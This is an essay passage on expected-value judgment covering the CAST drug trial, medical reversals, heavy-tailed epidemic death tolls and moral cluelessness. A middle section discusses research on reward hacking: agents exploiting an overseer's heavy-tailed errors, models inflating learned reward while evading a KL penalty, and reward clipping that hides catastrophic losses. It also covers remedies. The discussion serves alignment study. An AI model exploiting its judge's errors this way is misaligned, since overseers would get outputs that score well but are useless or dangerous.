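A type of heart attack called non-Q-wave often leaves living heart muscle with a poor blood supply. In the trial's placebo group, only 1.0% of patients who had had this type died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4.6% of the others, according to *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*. Among patients on the drugs, however, a non-Q-wave heart attack strongly predicted death. Karakasis and colleagues take this as a sign that poor blood supply was a major cause of the harm.

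Closer monitoring of the patients might not have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and nonfatal arrhythmias were about equally common in the two groups.

### How averages revealed the mistake

A death caused by the drugs looked much like a death from heart disease. At the placebo group's rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died or had a cardiac arrest anyway. The other 37 or so cases are the net harm, but nobody can tell which patients these were. If the drugs saved some people, they must have harmed more than 37.

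An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the danger. Among 50 such patients followed for ten months, about four would die or have a cardiac arrest on the drugs, compared with about two without them. Even data on many patients may not reveal the danger without a comparison group. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the drug companies saw no sign of it in data on more than 3,000 earlier patients. CAST found it with a quarter as many people on the drugs because it had a randomized placebo group.

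The size of trial needed to reveal the harm follows from the final rates, 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. For an outcome that happens with probability p, the variance per patient is p(1 − p). With n patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.083 × 0.917 + 0.035 × 0.965)/n) = √(0.110/n)

The difference in rates is 4.8 percentage points. With about 188 patients in each group, that difference equals two standard errors, so a trial with 376 patients would be on the edge of detecting the harm. Counting only deaths, the rates are 7.4% and 3.4%, and each group needs about 247 patients to reach the same threshold. CAST was several times larger, and its difference was four standard errors.

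A trial would need far fewer patients than that to be more accurate than the doctors' judgment. Suppose an expert had forecast that the drugs would reduce deaths and cardiac arrests by 30%, the same proportion by which the investigators hoped to reduce sudden deaths. That would be about 1 percentage point fewer than on placebo. The measured effect was an increase of 4.8 points, so the forecast would have been wrong by about 5.9 points (calculated before rounding). By the earlier break-even formula, a trial becomes more accurate than this forecast at about 32 patients in each group (0.110/0.059²).

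The number is so small because the forecast was for fewer deaths and arrests, and the drugs caused more. An expert who had forecast an increase of 3 percentage points would also have been wrong, but a trial would have needed about 320 patients in each group to do better than that forecast.

A trial with 32 patients in each group would still be weak evidence. It would show more deaths and arrests on the drugs about 71% of the time, fewer about 13% of the time, and a tie otherwise. Doctors who were confident in the drugs could reasonably have attributed a bad result to chance. DeMets and Friedman similarly write that if the monitoring board stopped the trial too early, doctors might go on prescribing the drugs, but if it waited too long, more patients in the trial would die.

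Early counts can also be wrong. After the investigators collected the reports missing in September 1988, the count for that date changed from 3 against 19 to 10 against 22. The difference fell from about 3.4 standard errors to 2.1 and would no longer have crossed the warning boundary.

Similarly, everyone took a drug during the screening period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused any of the deaths in it. When the investigators continued the trial with moricizine alone, they gave some patients a placebo or no treatment from the start. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the other group. The board stopped that trial as well.

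### When a trial can replace a judgment

A defender of expert judgment can reply that CAST was an unusually easy case for learning from outcomes. Thousands of patients had the same condition, the harm appeared within months, and deaths are easy to count. Society could also withstand the failure, though it was terrible for the people who died. One-off decisions and slow-acting treatments don't produce thousands of comparable outcomes to average within months.

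The decision to run CAST was also a judgment of expected value, since someone had to make it before seeing the results. An overseer who took the earlier disappointing trials seriously could have approved a trial of the drugs without approving their general use. The doctors' mistake was partly overconfidence, which an overseer can sometimes correct without seeing any new outcomes.

Applying a trial's results to other patients takes judgment too. Karakasis and colleagues accept CAST's findings but argue that doctors have wrongly extended them to nearly everyone with structural heart disease. Most of CAST's patients had weakened hearts, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. In one later study of patients with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar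 patients on other drugs.

That study wasn't randomized. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but doctors may have given flecainide to those who seemed healthier in ways the records didn't show. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on an alternative. Karakasis and colleagues say that this evidence is not strong enough to change practice.

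### How typical CAST is

Researchers call it a medical reversal when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than a lesser or earlier one. *A decade of reversal* (2013) searched one leading journal for reversals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) searched three general journals, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) searched three cancer journals.

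| Survey | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The last two surveys report lower figures, 13% and 4%, because their denominators include all trials, including those of new treatments. The shares in the table are more useful for judging how often accepted practice fails a test.

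These figures don't mean that 13% to 40% of medicine is useless. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, points out that researchers are probably more likely to test a controversial treatment than a well-established one. Suppose researchers test only the most doubtful tenth of practices, and 40% of those fail. If 5% of the rest would also fail, the share of all practices that don't work is 8.5%. Editors of leading journals may also prefer surprising results.

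The surveys' definitions also affect their results. Haslam and colleagues counted a practice as established if there was published proof that even a few doctors used it outside trials, and a trial as negative if its main result was not statistically significant. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit will miss it one time in five, so some reversed practices may work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues removed 19 cases that later reviews contradicted, but reviews confirmed only 53% of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive or missing for the rest.

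A reversal also doesn't have to involve harm, so these surveys can't show how often treatments that doctors confidently expect to help do harm instead, as in CAST. This does happen in other fields. Paramedics' chest compressions tend to get slower and shallower as they tire, so engineers built a machine to deliver ideal ones. In a trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, 3.1% of cardiac-arrest patients treated with the machine left the hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those treated by hand.

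## Pandemics: averages ruled by rare extremes

CAST could correct the doctors because each patient added at most one death to the total, so a few hundred patients gave a fairly stable average. An epidemic, however, may kill a thousand people or a hundred million. When a few extreme cases account for most of an average, someone who has studied hundreds of ordinary cases can still misjudge that average badly, and so can someone who averages the results.

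### An average that most samples miss

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. If the smallest possible value is 1, the chance that an outcome X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = 1/xᵃ

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose the losses from some action follow this distribution with a = 1.1. Half of them are below about 1.9, but the mean is 11. The largest 1% of losses account for about 66% of the mean, so someone who understands the other 99% perfectly but leaves out that 1% will estimate the mean at about 3.8.

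Someone who accounts for the tail when judging expected value still needs an accurate estimate of its exponent. An exponent of 1.2 gives a mean of 6, while 1.05 gives a mean of 21. The usual estimate of an exponent a from n past cases has a standard error of about a/√n, so an estimate of 1.1 from 484 cases would have a standard error of about 0.05. The range within two standard errors would still include means from 6 to infinity.

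Averaging outcomes works no better, because most samples give an average that is too low. A sample of 1,000 losses has an even chance of containing none above about 745, although losses that large supply half of the mean. For an exponent a between 1 and 2, the typical error of the mean of n losses shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/a)), which is n^(−1/11) here. Halving the error therefore takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as much data, compared with 4 times when the variance is finite.

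In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) say that with a tail exponent of about 1.13, a sample mean needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the mean of 30 observations from a bell curve. That exponent corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. They suggest treating any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

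The earlier break-even formula, s²/b², gives the number of trials after which averaged outcomes become more accurate than the judge. It assumes that s, the spread of outcomes, is finite. When the tail exponent is 2 or less, s is infinite and the formula no longer gives such a number. Both the judge's approval and the averaged outcomes are then unreliable, because they depend on extremes that hardly anyone has seen.

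### Seventy-two epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS) account for about 82% of the deaths. Removing only the Black Death would lower the average to 3.0 million.

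Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, roughly a third of the list. Their tail parameter is 1/a, where a is the exponent, so the mean is infinite if the parameter is 1 or more. They estimated the parameter at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62. The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, and they concede that more data might bring it below 1. The variance is finite only if the parameter is below 0.5, which they think is out of the question.

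An infinite mean can't be literally true, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the scale. They replace each toll Y with approximately

−H × ln(1 − Y/H)

where H is the world population, 7.7 billion. This barely changes any toll on record: the Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. But a toll close to 7.7 billion becomes enormous, so the stretched scale has no upper limit and they can fit an unbounded curve to it. Converting the curve back to real deaths gives a finite average, which they call the shadow mean.

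They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with a mean of 13.9 million in the records. Their own estimates seem to imply a higher figure. They got 20.1 million by using a scale derived for the whole list of epidemics, whereas the scale they fitted to the large epidemics gives about 57 million. With the same scale, a tail parameter one standard error lower or higher would give an average of about 14 million or 147 million. The cap on deaths guarantees that an average exists, but 72 epidemics are too few to estimate it precisely.

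Old death tolls are also unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of errors by randomly changing every toll by up to 20% and, separately, by dropping up to seven epidemics. They repeated each test 10,000 times, and the tail parameter consistently stayed above 1. This is good evidence that inaccurate records don't explain the result, but it can't make up for having so few large epidemics.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same data with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. The log-normal fits about as well and has a finite mean. The Pareto-type tail did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its fitted exponent kept rising as Corral raised the cutoff.

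Corral's curve has a finite mean of about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Counting those epidemics as killing everyone lowers the mean to about 14 million, which is still nearly three times the historical average.

### How growth produces heavy tails

Epidemics grow by multiplication, so modest uncertainty about the growth rate becomes extreme uncertainty about the outbreak's size. Suppose an outbreak grows by a factor of e^(rt) in t weeks, and the weekly rate r follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, which has a fairly thin tail. The growth factor then follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 10/t. The exponent falls to 2 after 5 weeks, which makes the variance infinite, and to 1 after 10 weeks, which makes the mean infinite too.

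Taleb and colleagues use this kind of model, and point out that exponential growth also makes a system chaotic. In the logistic map, x had to stay between 0 and 1, so errors could grow only so far, and the values of x settled into a stable distribution with an average of 1/2. In an outbreak, the harm itself grows exponentially. An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, but that can happen much too late to keep the average harm small.

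### The COVID-19 forecasting dispute

In June 2020, the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* introduced a debate about whether forecasting had failed in the pandemic. Both sides said it had, for different reasons.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the forecasts were badly wrong, usually too high. Officials in New York had planned for up to 140,000 hospital beds, but COVID-19 patients filled 18,569 when the number in intensive care began to fall. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month if Georgia reopened, and there were 896. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and models that considered only one kind of harm. They wanted better forecasts that gave full probability distributions, and they wanted modelers to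 keep checking them against results.

Taleb and colleagues objected to forecasting a single number. If deaths have a heavy tail, a forecast that happens to come true is no better supported than one that doesn't. They wanted governments to look at the extremes and act early, while that required little sacrifice.

Ioannidis and colleagues called this criticism a strawman, since serious modelers don't summarize a skewed distribution with one number. Taleb and colleagues replied that a distribution fitted to past data will leave out the largest events, which matter most. The statistician Andrew Gelman took a position between them in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), calling point forecasts "close to useless" and distributional forecasts "really hard".

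Later results support Gelman on the second point. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Ranges meant to contain the actual count 95% of the time did so less than half the time while the large waves were growing. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. Forecasting cases a few weeks ahead is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

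Ioannidis and colleagues also said that the list of 72 epidemics had "astounding selection bias", because people remember the worst outbreaks and thousands of others may each have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues answered that a study of extremes should select extremes, and that omitting small outbreaks doesn't change the shape of the tail.

Each side is right about a different quantity. If the historical record were missing 7,128 outbreaks that killed 2,000 people each, adding them would hardly change the tail exponent, but it would lower the average toll per outbreak from 4.9 million deaths to about 51,000. Someone who has just heard of a new outbreak needs the average as well as the exponent, because the average depends on how often outbreaks become great epidemics.

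The sharpest disagreement was about precaution. Taleb and colleagues argued that uncertainty strengthens the case for acting, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off while the plane is still on the ground. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted a short initial lockdown, when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible. But a long lockdown carries its own risk of extreme harm, and they cited an estimate of 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. They also asked how unlikely a disaster has to be before people may stop preparing for it.

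They added in the accepted version that methods for extremes are useful early on, and that ordinary averages become more useful as data accumulate. This seems right for a particular virus. If doctors establish that an infection kills at most 1% of those it infects, the worst possible toll falls from 7.7 billion to 77 million. Taleb and colleagues are right that such evidence tends to arrive after the cheapest time to act, and that the virus may mutate in the meantime.

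Neither side's record settles the dispute, because one pandemic is only one draw from the distribution, and a heavy tail is compatible with almost any single toll. In April 2020, Ioannidis estimated fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, but there were about 122,700 by the end of June. He and his coauthors acknowledged the error. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites an eventual toll of more than a million US deaths, and a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

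Warnings that people act on are also hard to score, because a forecast of disaster looks wrong if it leads to measures that prevent the disaster. An overseer who gives approval-based rewards has the same difficulty, since after blocking a dangerous action they never learn what the action would have caused.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that expected losses can be unlimited even without assuming a heavy tail at the start. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

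Weitzman assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing, and that people are learning about some basic feature of the world, such as how widely outcomes vary, from limited data. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is unknown, a forecaster has to average over all the spreads that the data allow. The resulting distribution has a heavier tail than any one bell curve, and he stresses that more data doesn't remove this heavy tail.

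In a simplified version, future consumption is today's level divided by X, where X follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. If an extra unit is worth 1 divided by the square of consumption, then an extra unit in the future is worth X² times as much as one today. The average of X² is infinite for any exponent of 2 or less, so people today should apparently give up almost everything to pass one certain unit on to the future.

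A floor under consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the floor:

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Average value of an extra future unit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37 |
| 0.01% | 397 |
| 0.0001% | 3,997 |

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem holds, and standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down, only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). A good reason to doubt the assumption about risk aversion is that people routinely accept tiny risks of death for modest gains, which they wouldn't do if they placed unlimited value on avoiding such risks. Other critics add that governments can respond as warnings accumulate, which would cut off part of the tail.

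Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities. The table supports him to some extent. Nordhaus can reasonably insist on a floor, but nobody has good evidence about whether it should be 1% or 0.01%, and the choice changes the result more than tenfold.

An overseer can also compare policies whose expected losses are infinite. Suppose two policies both have infinite expected losses, but the second makes losses of every size half as likely as the first does. The difference between their expected losses is undefined, yet the second policy is plainly safer. The choice is unclear only when one policy makes moderate losses less likely and extreme ones more likely.

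### Searching for the overseer's worst mistakes

So far the judge's errors have been a matter of bad luck. An agent trained on the judge's estimates will look for them.

Suppose many actions have benefits that follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, so each has an expected value of 6. An overseer estimates each exponent with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The action that looks best out of 10 will typically seem to have an exponent of about 1.12 and a value of about 9. The one that looks best out of 1,000 will typically seem to have an exponent of about 1.04 and a value of about 27. Small, normally distributed errors in the exponent therefore produce heavy-tailed errors in the estimated value.

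*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how errors like these can affect language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers who train a model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is supposed to keep the new model where the reward is accurate. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability/original probability) over the new model's responses.

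Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail. A model can keep nearly all its responses the same and give a response with an extremely high reward slightly more often. In the table, the original rewards follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 and a mean of 1.5. The new model gives responses with rewards above some threshold t with probability 10/t. The last column is for a different penalty.

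| Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | New average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 16.5 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The reward rises elevenfold while the KL penalty approaches zero. If the extra reward is all error, the responses are no more useful than before. With a bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

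The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think other results are more likely in many cases. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time and mostly found light ones. The highest-reward text a search program found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

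They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the responses, assuming quality has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that whether too much optimization is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. But independence is a strong assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and finds that optimization can do harm even when the errors are light-tailed.

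In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show how the distribution of a judge's errors affects a simple kind of optimization, in which a model writes N responses and the judge picks the one with the highest score. They assume that true quality has an upper limit. With independent bell-curve errors, more responses always help, and the quality of the chosen one eventually approaches the maximum. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, quality levels off below the maximum. If responses are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and the errors have a scale of 1, it levels off at 0.73. With still heavier tails, quality rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random response.

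Even when a judge's errors follow a bell curve, picking the top-scoring response can be worse than picking at random if the judge is least reliable about bad responses. Suppose good responses are worth 1 and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1, while bad responses are worth 0 and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. A bad response is then about 200 times as likely as a good one to score above 5, so the top scorer among a very large number of responses will almost always be bad. This is a serious worry for approval-based rewards, because an overseer is likely to make the largest errors about the plans they understand least.

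Failures of this kind were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in public data, and every failure in the tail occurred in code generation. In a separate mathematics test, one reward model did badly when it was given the answers without the questions. Its chosen answers were most often correct when it picked from 4 candidates, and accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower when it picked from 256. But these tests can't rule out failures in longer searches. In simulations with a tail only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, quality was still rising at 512 responses, although in theory it must eventually fall.

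### What the remedies give up

A penalty based on Rényi divergence of order 2 can block the trick in the table. This divergence depends on the squares of the probability ratios, so it grows when a model makes an extremely rare response much more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that penalties of this family limit how much the reward can inflate, for a class of tails that are heavy but thinner than a Pareto tail. In the paper's experiments, which used deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward, such penalties kept the reward closer to true quality than KL did. However, they also make it hard for a model to learn a response that is rare and truly excellent.

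A more direct remedy is to cap the harm an action can do. If losses in the first example can't exceed 100, exponents of 1.05 and 1.2 give means of about 5.1 and 4.0, instead of 21 and 6, so the overseer hardly needs to know the exponent. A laboratory can cap harm through containment, and a trading firm can do so by limiting the size of each position. But a cap also rules out every project that could do more harm than it allows, including those with a small chance of an enormous benefit.

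Capping the reward is much easier than capping the harm, but capping only the reward can be dangerous. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its rewards to a fixed range, so the part of a gain or loss outside that range has no effect on its reward. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10 million, for an expected loss of 1,000. If the reward caps losses at 100, the expected loss calculated from the reward is 0.01.

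An overseer can also judge the tail separately, by refusing any action whose chance of disaster exceeds some limit and comparing the rest by their averages. The Dutch do roughly this when they plan defenses against floods expected once in 10,000 years. A probability can't exceed 1, so it is easier to estimate than a heavy-tailed average. But an overseer needs about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 10,000. Where nobody can run that many, the overseer may have only a range of probabilities.

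Taleb and colleagues object that a probability doesn't measure how bad the disaster would be, and a flood that kills a hundred people counts the same under a limit of this kind as one that kills a million. Ioannidis and colleagues' question also remains, because somebody has to choose the limit, and a strict one may rule out precautions that carry risks of their own. With such a limit, the overseer no longer has a single scale for weighing a small loss of safety against a large benefit.

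Smaller steps can also help, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend for MONA. In the growth model, stopping to reassess after 5 weeks instead of 10 raises the exponent from 1 to 2, which makes the average finite. Taleb and colleagues favor early measures for this reason, such as quarantining travelers and preventing superspreading events. Similarly, a judge who picks among responses can pick among fewer. Gui and colleagues choose the limit on one half of the data and check it on the other, but a limited search misses whatever a longer one would have found.

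Taking small steps protects people only if they can stop in time, and an action that releases a dangerous virus does its damage in one step. Risks also add up. An agent that takes 10,000 separate steps, each with one chance in 10,000 of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. An overseer who approves each step because its risk is negligible also needs to limit the total risk.

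## Distant consequences: do unforeseeable effects cancel out?

People can eventually count an epidemic's deaths, even if they couldn't forecast them, but nobody can count most consequences of an ordinary act, which unfold over centuries and leave no record of what caused them. In his 2000 article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness", the philosopher James Lenman argued that this ignorance defeats consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The usual reply is that people should judge acts by expected value, and that unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to it on balance.

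### How small acts change who is born

In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller (2020) quotes a story of Lenman's. Around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a German village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

Richard's position was not unusual. Hitler's family tree has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places. According to Shiller, most people of that time who had any descendants in the 20th century were ancestors of Hitler.

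Even minor acts can have such effects. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born, who lives a different life and delays other people in turn.

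MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the objection that when an act changes who is later born, its hidden effects dwarf the foreseeable ones. If only actual consequences matter, people can then hardly ever tell whether an act is right. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust also changed who was later born, so people could hardly tell whether it was right either. But it was plainly wrong, so on this argument consequentialism must be false.

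### Why the effects themselves don't cancel

Some philosophers hoped that an act's effects fade with time. G. E. Moore suggested this in 1903, and in 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves answers that the difference between two children's whole lives usually matters more than helping one person across a road, and that the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation.

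The good and bad effects offset each other only partly. If an act has n independent effects, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total's average distance from zero is about √(2n/π), which grows with n. For 10,000 effects, that distance is about 80, and the total is exactly zero only about 0.8% of the time. If helping the old lady is worth 1, the hidden effects will almost always outweigh it, and helping will turn out better overall only about 50.4% of the time.

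Greaves therefore accepts Lenman's claim about actual consequences, that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

### The symmetry argument

Expected value gives a different answer. Greaves's argument goes as follows:

1. Take any distant event that the choice might affect, such as the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.
2. Perhaps helping the old lady leads to the dictator and walking on doesn't. Or perhaps walking on leads to the dictator and helping doesn't.
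3. Every story of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that is exactly as plausible.
4. Both possibilities therefore deserve the same probability, p.
5. If the dictator does harm D, the first possibility changes the expected value of helping, compared with walking on, by −pD. The second changes it by +pD, so together they contribute nothing.
6. The same is true of every other unforeseeable event, so only foreseeable effects can give one act a higher expected value than the other.

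Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely, even if it remains very unlikely. For example, if an act is known to double a one-in-a-million risk of some harm, that harm counts as a foreseeable effect.

Equally large good and bad distant effects cancel in expected value only if they are equally likely. Suppose helping is worth 1 directly and also changes the value of the distant future by +M or −M. At equal odds, the distant effects add 0.5M − 0.5M = 0 to the expected value and M² to the variance. If M is 10,000, the standard deviation is 10,000, but the expected value of helping is still 1.

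If the odds are 50.1% to 49.9% in favor of the good effect, the distant effects add 0.501 × 10,000 − 0.499 × 10,000 = 20 to the expected value of helping. If the odds are reversed, the distant effects subtract 20, and helping has an expected value of 1 − 20 = −19. Odds of 50.005% to 49.995% in favor of the bad effect would cancel the direct benefit.

In practice, observing outcomes wouldn't reveal such a small imbalance. An overseer who assumed equal odds would have a bias of 20, so by the earlier break-even formula, the average of observed outcomes would become more accurate than the overseer's estimate only after 250,000 trials (10,000²/20²). Each trial would take centuries, and we can observe only one.

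### Lenman's doubts about equal odds

Lenman objected that step 4 relies on the principle of indifference, under which people assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single color. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2. If they are ten colors, including red, it is 1/10.

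Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some narrower version must be true. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin with sides labeled heads and tails, any probability other than 1/2 for heads seems arbitrary. She adds that doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials, because statisticians usually start from probabilities that favor no hypothesis. That example is weaker, since some schools of statistics don't use starting probabilities, and in a trial as large as CAST those probabilities make little difference.

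The problem with the book does not seem to arise in the old lady's case. Anyone who divides the story in which helping her leads to the dictator into ten versions must also divide its counterpart into ten, so the two stories remain equally likely. Greaves points out that without some principle requiring this equality, nobody could criticize a person who arbitrarily assigned a 90% probability to one of the two stories.

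In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason argues that the principle has no independent defense but that practical rationality can't do without it. Giving it up would therefore damage much more than consequentialism.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that shares its title with Lenman's article, tries to avoid the principle altogether. It argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until somebody gives a reason to revise that figure, and that "the child might be an ancestor of a future Hitler" is a reason only if the risk is greater when the child lives than when the child dies. This puts the burden of proof on the critic, but it doesn't establish that the distant effects average zero. Someone who has no idea of the odds could just as easily refuse to give a figure. Greaves's counterpart stories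 are a better reason for choosing zero.

### Is ignorance the same as zero?

Lenman also called it "surely a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance as if it came from knowing that an act has no significant effects. An example in the Forum essay shows how the two cases differ. A god hands you a box, and opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You have no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but you should care enormously which it will do, and wish you knew.

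The value of information measures this difference. In the calculation with M at 10,000, suppose someone could learn the sign of the distant effects before deciding whether to help. They would help only when the sign was positive, for an average of 0.5 × 10,001, or about 5,000. Without the information, they do best by helping every time, for an average of 1. If they already knew that helping had no distant effects, the same inquiry would be worth nothing. Helping is therefore the better choice in both cases when nobody can learn more, but when somebody can, far more research is justified if the distant effects are unknown than if they are known to be zero.

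Lenman also worries that a single life is "a drop in the ocean" beside the hidden stakes, so the reason to save it must be very weak. He adds that this would weaken some reasons more than others, since the reason for an act with few hidden effects would keep more of its force. MIT OpenCourseWare and the Forum essay both answer that saving a life is worth just as much when other lives are also at stake. The hidden effects make saving the life less likely to decide which act turns out best, but they don't reduce how much it adds to the expected value.

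Lenman could still ask why anyone should follow expected value when it gives so little information about how things will turn out. As MIT OpenCourseWare presents his view, the only possible justification is that following it actually produces the best results, and nobody can know that either. The Forum essay replies that no other rule a person could identify would be expected to do better over many repetitions, if necessary across different possible worlds. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10,000, however, it would take 400 million independent repetitions for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

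A stronger defense is that the alternative gives bad advice even in a single case. Jackson's physician knows that the safe drug won't turn out best, but should still prescribe it. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) defends consequentialism differently, by comparing Lenman's argument to skepticism about the external world. Ignorance of what is best doesn't show that nothing is best, just as being unable to know what the world is like wouldn't show that there is no world.

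### Do distant effects fade after all?

The symmetry argument works only if the odds are equal or very nearly equal. Shiller gives a reason to expect this for ordinary acts. If chance is a real feature of the world, Richard's mercy led to a vast range of possible futures, and withholding it would have done so too. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't make it more likely to be on top after a fair shuffle. Similarly, Richard's choice may have changed the chance that Hitler himself would be born, but barely changed the chance that someone like him would be.

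Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. After each toss, the player keeps the coin if it landed on its usual side and otherwise switches to the other coin. The choice of first coin changes the chance of heads on the nth toss by 0.96ⁿ, which is about 1.7 percentage points on the 100th toss.

With large stakes, even 1.7 points can matter. If the last toss pays +10,000 for heads and −10,000 for tails, the choice of the first coin changes the expected payoff as follows:

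| Number of tosses | Change in the chance of heads | Change in the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 percentage points | 337 |
| 200 | 0.03 percentage points | 5.7 |
| 300 | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.1 |

The effect shrinks by 4% with each toss, so it disappears unless the stakes grow by more than about 4% per toss. Shiller's argument is about chance in the laws of nature, and such chance may not exist. But ignorance affects expected value in the same way. In the logistic map, a small uncertainty about the starting value was enough to make every long-range forecast equal to the long-run average, even though the rule was deterministic.

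Shiller accepts that some acts change long-term trends. The coin example works because each toss can reverse the effect of the one before, whereas a law, an invention or a larger population may keep pushing the future in the same direction.

### When there are reasons on both sides

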